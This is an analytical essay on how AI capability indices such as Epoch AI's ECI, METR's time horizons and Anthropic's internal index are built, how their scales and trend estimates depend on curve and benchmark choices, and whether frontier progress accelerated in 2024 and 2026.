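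Epoch AI already adjusts ECI scores for guessing, but its published formula has no separate ceiling. In a different index, built from results on the second version of WeirdML, Epoch AI corrected for both before fitting the curve:

corrected score = max(0, (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate))

With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, a raw score of 86% becomes an adjusted score of 90%. WeirdML's creator supplied the guessing rates and ceilings, so Epoch AI did not have to estimate them.

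For most benchmarks nobody knows the ceiling that accurately, and the correction is sensitive to it. In the example, a ceiling of 97% would give a corrected score of 85%, or 1.7 logits, while a ceiling of 90% would give 94%, or 2.7 logits. The correction can remove a bias, but scores near the ceiling remain imprecise.

Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark is saturated. It wouldn't work here because the leading model would get a corrected score of 100%, which has an infinite logit, and each new record would change every other model's corrected score.

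Another option is to estimate the ceiling along with everything else. Land and Bikel do this for individual questions with a four-parameter curve:

probability of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

If the strongest models keep missing a question, its estimated ceiling falls. The ceiling stays high for a hard question with a correct answer key, because the best models eventually get it right.

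Fitting all four parameters for every question would involve about 80,000 unknowns, and the search can end at a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore estimate the models' abilities first, using questions on which better models generally do better, and then fit each question separately. Even so, the estimated ceiling can depend on where the search starts. They get more reliable results by testing whether a ceiling of 0% or 100% better fits a question's responses. Of the 200 questions this test ranks as most suspicious, 95% have wrong answer keys.

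Whole-benchmark scores give an index much less evidence about where a benchmark's ceiling lies. If the best models have scored 80%, 85% and 88%, the ceiling might be 90%, or the benchmark might have a shallow slope and plenty of room for higher scores. Scores from later models would distinguish these cases, but they show the ceiling clearly only once the benchmark has stopped being useful. Checking a random sample of the questions by hand would give an independent estimate of the ceiling much earlier.

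### Other curve shapes

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%:

score = slope × (capability − difficulty), limited to between 0% and 100%

Here difficulty is the point at which scores begin to rise above zero. The two versions have the same number of unknowns and fit about equally well:

| Measure | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
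| R² (higher is better) | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error in cross-validation (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |

The clipped line does slightly better on R² and error, while the logistic curve does slightly better on AIC, a standard score for comparing statistical models. R² and error appear to be calculated on held-out scores, whereas AIC describes the fit to the data used, which would explain the disagreement. Neither curve is convincingly better.

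Yet a clipped line and a logistic curve can imply different trends, and a good fit to the scores can't show which is right. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test one year, then 65%, 80% and 95% in the next three. On the clipped line, progress is steady. On the logistic curve, the yearly gains are 0.62, 0.77 and 1.56 logits, so progress seems to be 2.5 times as fast in the last year as in the first.

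The choice of curve matters less when an index has many overlapping tests. While one test is nearing its maximum, a harder one is in the middle of its range, where the logistic curve is almost straight. The two versions should therefore give similar long-run trends wherever each generation of models has several mid-range scores. Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% helps ensure this. Ho and colleagues compared how well the curves predict scores, so a useful next step would be to compare the frontier trends the curves produce.

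Both versions also assume that the curve relating scores to ability has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which is harder to defend. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its success rate on each step follows a logistic curve. As the model's ability rises from 1 to 5 in equal increments, its success rate on the whole task goes from 4% to 28%, 62%, 83% and 94%. Under the standard curve, the first gain would count as 2.1 logits and the last as 1.1. Steady progress on long agentic tasks could therefore look like rapid progress followed by a slowdown. Real steps aren't independent, and models can often fix their mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

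### Whether a straight trend is a finding

Epoch AI says the ECI's frontier trend sped up with the first reasoning models and has been linear since September 2024. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line to their frontier.

The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the trend to be straight. Ho and colleagues also tested it on artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, and it could detect the change. This is good evidence that the method can detect an acceleration under favorable conditions. But the artificial benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, and the researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%. The test therefore excluded saturated scores and irregular gaps in difficulty between benchmarks, which are the conditions most likely to distort a real trend.

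Test creators aim new benchmarks at the weaknesses of current models, so test difficulty tends to follow model capability. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year and each test stays in use while the best score rises from 12% to 88%. A test with a slope of 1 covers 4 units and lasts two years. If the next test has a slope of 2, it covers only 2 units and lasts one year. A fit that wrongly gave both tests a slope of 1 would show 4 units of progress in two years, then 4 in one, so progress would appear to double in speed. The opposite mistake could make a real acceleration look like a straight line.

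Epoch AI assumes that benchmarks have similar slopes. This is sensible for a single benchmark, but it could bias a long trend if test creators gradually moved toward steeper or shallower tests. Linking tests through enough models with scores on both would prevent this bias.

The timing of new tests can also distort the trend line. If a hard test arrives late, the best models from the preceding months have only near-maximum scores on older tests, and the index may underestimate their capabilities. The first models to take the new test then seem to jump ahead. Such delays could become more common. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that writing hard questions requires people who work near the frontier of human ability in a field and can still establish the right answers.

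Running the new test on the previous year's models can correct the distortion in the trend line. A few of these scores near the middle of the range would help more than many extra scores above 95%.

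## What one point on an index means

The slope of a trend line is a number of points per year, which tells a reader little without some idea of what a point is. What anyone can conclude from the numbers depends on the type of scale:

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | What one may say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | "A is higher than B" | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of gaps | "A gained twice as much as B" | Degrees Celsius |
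| Ratio | Order, gaps and a true zero | "A is twice as much as B" | Hours |

A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as one from 10°C to 20°C, even when measured in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

A benchmark score of 40% means twice as many correct answers as a score of 20%, so percentages are a ratio scale for correct answers. They are only an ordinal scale for ability, because the second 20 points may take much more or much less ability than the first. Elo ratings are an interval scale for winning chances, because a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or champions.

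Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that the scale has a true zero, so scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the same two models score 2.65 and 1.81, and the same calculation would give 46%.

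### The two anchors

In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort scores 150. Each draw of the Bayesian sampler gives every model a capability on an internal scale. Epoch AI then shifts and stretches each draw so that these two models, the anchors, score exactly 130 and 150, which is why their scores have no uncertainty.

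The uncertainty in the anchors appears in the other models' scores instead. Suppose the anchors are 2 internal units apart in one draw, and a third model is 1 unit above GPT-5. The third model scores 160. If the anchors are 2.2 units apart in the next draw and the third model is still 1 unit above GPT-5, it scores 159.1. A model's published interval therefore describes its position relative to the anchors.

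A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to keep these anchors as new benchmarks were added, but the FAQ says that Epoch AI may revisit them. Suppose Epoch AI set GPT-5 to 100 and Claude Fable 5.2, now at 174, to 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall to about 17 and would now have an error bar, and Fable 5.2 would no longer have one. The order of the models, the relative sizes of the gaps and the predicted benchmark scores would all stay the same.

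The College Board, which runs the SAT, made a similar change to the test's scale in 1995. The old scale dated from 1941, when the average was 500, but students who graduated in 1990 had averaged 424 in verbal and 476 in math. The new scale reset both averages to about 500, so an old verbal score of 500 became 580 and an old math score of 500 became 520. The change didn't affect students' answers, and it kept their ranking the same apart from some new ties. But a plot of the published averages would seem to show a large rise in verbal ability in a single year unless the older averages were converted.

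Unlike moving the ECI's anchors, the SAT conversion was nonlinear, so some gaps that had been equal on the old scale became unequal on the new one. Both scales put students in essentially the same order, and no one could tell from the answers alone which scale had the right gaps.

### Why equal intervals are an assumption

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI has this problem too. The three-model example from earlier shows why. With a slope of 1 for both tests, the models had capabilities of 0, 2 and 4. Now replace each capability and difficulty x with eˣ, and replace the logistic curve with:

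score = capability / (capability + difficulty)

| Model | Original scale | Stretched scale | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Middle | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| New | 4 | 54.6 | 98% | 50% |

Both versions give the same scores. The two steps between models are equal on the original scale, but on the stretched scale the second is more than seven times as large as the first, so the same progress looks explosive instead of steady. Any other stretch that preserves the order would also give the same scores, provided that the curves change to match. The equal steps came from the choice of a logistic curve, and more test results of the same kind would not change that.

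Data can favor one curve over another if we assume that every test's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis notes that chess statisticians switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because the normal curve predicted too few upsets. But there is no obvious reason for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks to share one shape. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the scores determine only the order of the models.

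Epoch AI's claim about ten points is true in the narrow sense that, under its formula, a given gain in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting level. The factor differs between benchmarks. One point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI, and ten points multiply them by about 2.2 and 8.2. An Elo point, by contrast, multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent.

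Even if all benchmarks had the same slope, the odds of answering questions correctly wouldn't be the same thing as ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a math test has 2.25 times the odds of someone who gets four, but few people would call them 2.25 times as good at math.

Impressions of real models don't match the scale well either. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the early estimates. Lewis's simpler explanation is that nothing in the method ties its intervals to how impressive a model seems.

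### How much the choice of curve matters

The comments on the essay mostly accept its argument. One commenter writes that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another points out that temperature is similar, since one could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvins is the same increase as going from 100 to 1,000, and scientists settled on a scale that works. On this view, an index needs to predict outcomes that people care about, but it doesn't have to be the one true measure of capability.

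A commenter also asked for a sensitivity analysis, such as refitting the ECI with several common curves. Lewis replied that this would probably change exact values and some rankings but keep the broad order and the roughly steady rise. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone, without the gaps between scores, looks similar. The clipped line that Ho and colleagues tried fits about as well as the logistic curve.

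The choice of curve matters more for comparing particular gaps, especially near the top of a test. On a logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger gain than going from 50% to 90%. On a normal curve, it is about 80% as large as the gain from 50% to 90%, and on a clipped line it is less than a quarter as large. Overlapping tests reduce these differences in the full fit, but a statement such as "this release gained 20% more than the last one" still depends on the curve.

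Some useful statements don't depend on what one point on the index means. For example, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and GLM-5.1 reached about the same ECI eight months later, in April 2026. Stretching any part of the ECI scale wouldn't change that lag.

### Familiar models and named benchmarks

Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between two well-known models as a unit. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini at high effort is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. In an early version of the ECI data, the whole jump is about 24 points, so Fable 5.2 is roughly as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. This comparison is meaningful to people who have used the older models, but it doesn't show which tasks the newer one can do, and people remember only vaguely how good GPT-4 was.

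Expected benchmark scores give points on the index a more concrete meaning. According to Epoch AI, a model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The 20 points between the anchors correspond to a rise from 7% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and from 1% to 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. In the simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, an ECI of about 162 corresponds to a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and an ECI of about 176 corresponds to 95%.

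Individual models can score far from these expectations, even when the expectations are accurate on average. In the early data, six models with ECIs between 136.2 and 136.5 have scores on OTIS Mock AIME. Among them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking scored 22%, while a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's output scored 51%.

### Converting points into hours

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats METR's time horizons as less of a problem than most benchmark scores because hours have a meaning outside AI. But a natural unit doesn't make a trend safe to extend. A commenter on Lewis's essay liked revenue as a measure, but noted that if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic would be earning as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

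Ho and colleagues linked their scale to the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for validation. The line had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The resulting formula gives the horizon in what must be minutes:

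horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The conversion to ECI points takes three steps:

1. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.65 − 1.81).
2. The horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.84), or about 22, which is nearly 4.5 doublings.
3. The same gap is 20 ECI points, so the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points.

Epoch AI gives a figure of roughly 5 points per doubling at the time of the ECI's launch. One ECI point therefore makes the horizon about 15% to 17% longer. (The paper's value for GPT-5 is for high effort, while the anchor is medium effort, but the two were within half a point in the early data.)

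The paper gives inconsistent figures for how long the horizon takes to double at its trend of 0.55 units a year, around 5 months in the text and 4 in a footnote. The formula gives 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months would require an increase of only 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's confidence interval.

This link doesn't settle whether progress is steady or exponential. The ECI rises by roughly the same amount each time the horizon doubles, and one commenter on Lewis's essay called the two trends the same thing in different units. Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but this doesn't imply that the model is twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, that step would have been larger than all earlier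 progress in AI, which Lewis considers implausible.

### Whether the formula still works in 2026

The ECI and METR trends still match in speed. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, 5 points per doubling would mean one doubling every 130 days. According to Metavert, METR's data give about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

For individual models, the formula is much less accurate. To use it, an ECI value first has to be converted to the paper's scale:

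capability ≈ 1.81 + 0.042 × (ECI − 130)

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the 2025 formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 124 hours | none |

The formula gives barely half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Part of the difference may arise because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude's strength in software probably also contributes. METR's estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two, so the formula is still usable as a rough guide.

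Forecasts of the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how quickly such errors matter. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted METR's horizons to capability scores and predicted about 16 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, predicted around 40 hours.

The 2025 formula can produce either answer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads values of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Entering 161 in the formula gives 17 hours for Mythos Preview. Starting from Opus 4.6's measured 12 hours and applying the formula's growth rate to the eight-point difference gives 41 hours.

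METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, but its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't show which forecast is closer. By the 2025 formula, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to an ECI of about 161, which Claude Opus 5 had reached by July. The 124-hour horizon for Fable 5.2, about three working weeks, is therefore an extrapolation that no one can check with any current set of timed tasks.

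## Whether the measured trend depends on the benchmarks included

The most quoted figure from these indices is a growth rate, usually cited to argue that AI progress is steady or has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record when they came out. It rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year of progress was therefore about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 ECI points.

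That line has since proved too low. Extending it from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives a frontier of about 166 ECI points, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Ho and colleagues had already found in their own data that a forecast made in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the following year. They attributed this to reasoning models, which spread quickly after that date.

Epoch AI updated the trend with data from September 2026 and fitted two lines instead of one. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024, which equals nearly nine months of progress at the slower pace.

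### How much depends on GPT-4

Thirteen models determine the faster line and ten determine the slower one. Leaving out o1-mini, the first model on the faster line, lowers that line's slope only slightly, from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year.

The slower line depends heavily on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because the next record came almost a year later. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine records rises by 10.8 points a year, compared with 6.4 when it is included. Reasoning models would then have improved 1.3 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times.

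GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the March version 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June version 121.9. If the March version had the June version's score, the slower line would rise by about 8 points a year.

If GPT-4's published score is too high, the acceleration was smaller than it looks. If the score is right, the frontier barely moved for a year and then sped up in early 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' data fit the second account. Their algorithm placed the break in April 2024 (March in their chart's caption), with the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. But their early trend also relies on GPT-4, so it doesn't independently support that account. I think the records show that progress sped up during 2024, but they are too sparse to show that reasoning models doubled the pace.

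### Leaving benchmarks out

Researchers were concerned about the choice of benchmarks before these indices existed. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) argued that the choice of tasks can decide which machine learning method appears best. Zhang and Hardt (2024) compared multi-task benchmarks to voting systems and found that trivial changes alter the rankings more easily when the tasks are more diverse.

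Both papers are about rankings, where small differences matter. A trend over several years should be less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, because the gaps between generations of models are much larger. Still, Nordhaus's two PC benchmarks ranked machines almost identically but gave quite different growth rates, so the trend's sensitivity has to be tested separately.

Ho and colleagues refitted their scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend cannot come from a single benchmark or a small group of them.

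Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the slope to 0.42. The new interval, 0.37 to 0.46, barely overlaps the original, but the two slopes are compatible if progress was slower before 2023. The break still appeared in mid-2024, but the factor fell to about 1.7.

Randomly dropping benchmarks can't reveal a bias that they all share. Suppose real progress is 0.35 units a year, and training aimed at tests adds another 0.2 a year on every benchmark. Each of the 100 selections would still give a slope of about 0.55, and the narrow range of results would look like evidence that 0.55 was the real rate.

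The same is true if most of the benchmarks are of one kind. Suppose a program can check the answers on 30 of the 38. A random half would include about 15 of those and four others, and it could never consist mainly of the others because there are only eight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only some of the economically important tasks.

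### Benchmarks that developers report

A more targeted test is to split the benchmarks by a suspected source of bias. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally difficult.

The two groups need a common zero and unit, so the researchers put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor and repeated the comparison with different anchors. On average, models came out 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. (The paper calls it a sixth of a year, which is slightly too low.)

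They then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because with only 19 benchmarks the gap would probably have had to reach about 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress, to be significant. The test also compares the level of the scores, not their growth. The trend would be unaffected if developers had always inflated their results by 0.12 units. Inflation that grew from zero to 0.24 units over two years might have the same average, but it would account for 0.12 units of apparent progress a year, more than a fifth of the trend.

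The split is also rough because developers can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it, and training for one coding test may raise scores on another.

### Four measures of acceleration

Comparing different kinds of tests gets around some of these problems. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures:

| Measure | Main content | Acceleration |
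|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many kinds of benchmark | Yes |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Software tasks | Yes |
| Combined math index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and competition problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine learning tasks | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. It mainly compared the size of the errors up to six months ahead.

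Across the three measures that accelerated, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best forecasts. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep as the other. But several curves that steepen over time did about as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but does little to establish whether it is still speeding up.

The conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data. One of these used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another spread each gain evenly over the days between two records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

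The exception, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. Ho and colleagues classed the original WeirdML as not optimized-for, but classed three benchmarks used in the math index as optimized-for. One would expect this pattern if the acceleration came partly from training for the kinds of tests that developers report. But WeirdML V2 is only one benchmark, and Epoch AI had only about a year of its results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

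Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This makes the tasks convenient for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success.

### Detecting an acceleration as it happens

A government or developer that worries about a sudden acceleration needs to notice it within months. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to measure how quickly their method could detect one. They generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over a decade, gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, and made progress speed up in 2027. They fitted the usual scale to the scores and looked for a break in the frontier trend.

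With moderate noise, if all models sped up, the method detected within two to three months that the pace had doubled. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, but by less.

The drawback is that the method often raises false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. If the pace really doubled in one year out of five, and the method caught every doubling but also raised a false alarm in 38% of the other years, only about 40% of its alarms would be real.

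Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof. The break in the historical data was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold increase they required, so the method would not have flagged the one acceleration that most researchers now accept.

### Whether the ECI and time horizons share an error

METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, their doubling time fell from about seven months to four. This is a 1.75-fold acceleration, close to Ho and colleagues' own figure of 1.95.

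The two measures might be wrong in the same way, because both follow the same frontier models, use a logistic curve, and rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. If developers began training models much more intensively on such tasks in 2024, both measures would rise faster even if other abilities kept improving at the old pace.

But the two measures don't share every source of error. METR bases the difficulty of its tasks on how long they take humans, so a bad link between an old benchmark and a new one can't have caused the acceleration in its results. METR also runs the tests itself, which rules out selective reporting by developers. The agreement between the two measures is therefore good evidence of a real change in coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence of a change in other work.

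The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work that people have to judge, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Even allowing for better test conditions, recent progress on such work has been very fast. The index doesn't go back far enough to show whether progress was slower before 2024.

Revenue is a longer series that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing 10-fold a year compared with 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total.

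A frontier trend can get steeper even though no developer has changed its pace. This happens when a developer that started behind but improves faster takes the lead. Fitting a separate trend for each developer avoids this problem but leaves fewer models in each trend.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, from both public and internal benchmarks. AECI values are not comparable with those of the public index. Other developers can't train on the internal benchmarks, and Anthropic can include models it hasn't released. But outsiders can't check whether these benchmarks favor the skills Anthropic has been working on.

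The first signs of a new acceleration on this index came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimated the change of pace with the break at different models:

| Break at | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 times |

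The estimated acceleration more than doubled when the break was moved by one model, because so few models came after the break. Epoch AI's September data for the public ECI include no score for Mythos Preview, so the jump can't be confirmed from those data.

The company returned to the question in its system cards, which describe each new model's tests and risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for a Haiku model listed an acceleration of about 1.7 times.

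### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR then examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

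METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that some news coverage omitted. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

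The main published measure, AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. That range is wider than the interval, so the analysts' choices added at least as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, lower than for Anthropic's models alone. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is only catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would make the Anthropic figure the better guide.

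As a rough check, the table shows the slopes of straight lines fitted to the records in the public ECI. The data are from Epoch AI's September release and run to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The last row adds Claude Fable 5.2, whose score comes from Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method and may not be strictly comparable.

| Records | Dividing point | Earlier pace | Later pace | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
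| All developers, from September 2024 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 times |
| All developers, from September 2024 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.7 | 18.3 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, from February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.2 | 18.9 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, with Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.2 | 23.2 | 1.8 times |

All four rows point toward faster progress, and the last is close to METR's 1.9. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's private benchmarks created the acceleration. But moving the dividing point by two months, or adding one model, changes the result considerably. Fable 5.2's score is also at the very top of the range Epoch AI had predicted for a record at that date, about 164 to 174, so a few more releases would help show whether the pace has changed.

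Unreleased models are another reason for the higher internal estimate. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

However, mixing released and unreleased models can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose Anthropic releases its models two months after finishing them. Adding an unreleased model at the end of the series then brings in two extra months of progress, which makes a steady pace look about 17% faster over the final year. That is more than the 12% increase from 1.7 to 1.9. Dating every model from when it was first available inside the company would remove this effect.

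AECI was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but for most of the case for doubling they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

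### What depends on the number

Small differences in the estimated acceleration can have large implications. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has two main steps:

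1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

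Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times, and suggests about 10 times after accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. These steps magnify any uncertainty in the measured trend. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 3 times as fast and labor to speed up 9 times. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 in place of 2, the same steps give 1.8 times for algorithms and about 3 times for labor.

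The number also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains, the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early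 warning threshold.

Current indices aren't precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depended only on the observed ratio would be almost impossible to apply near the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current models.
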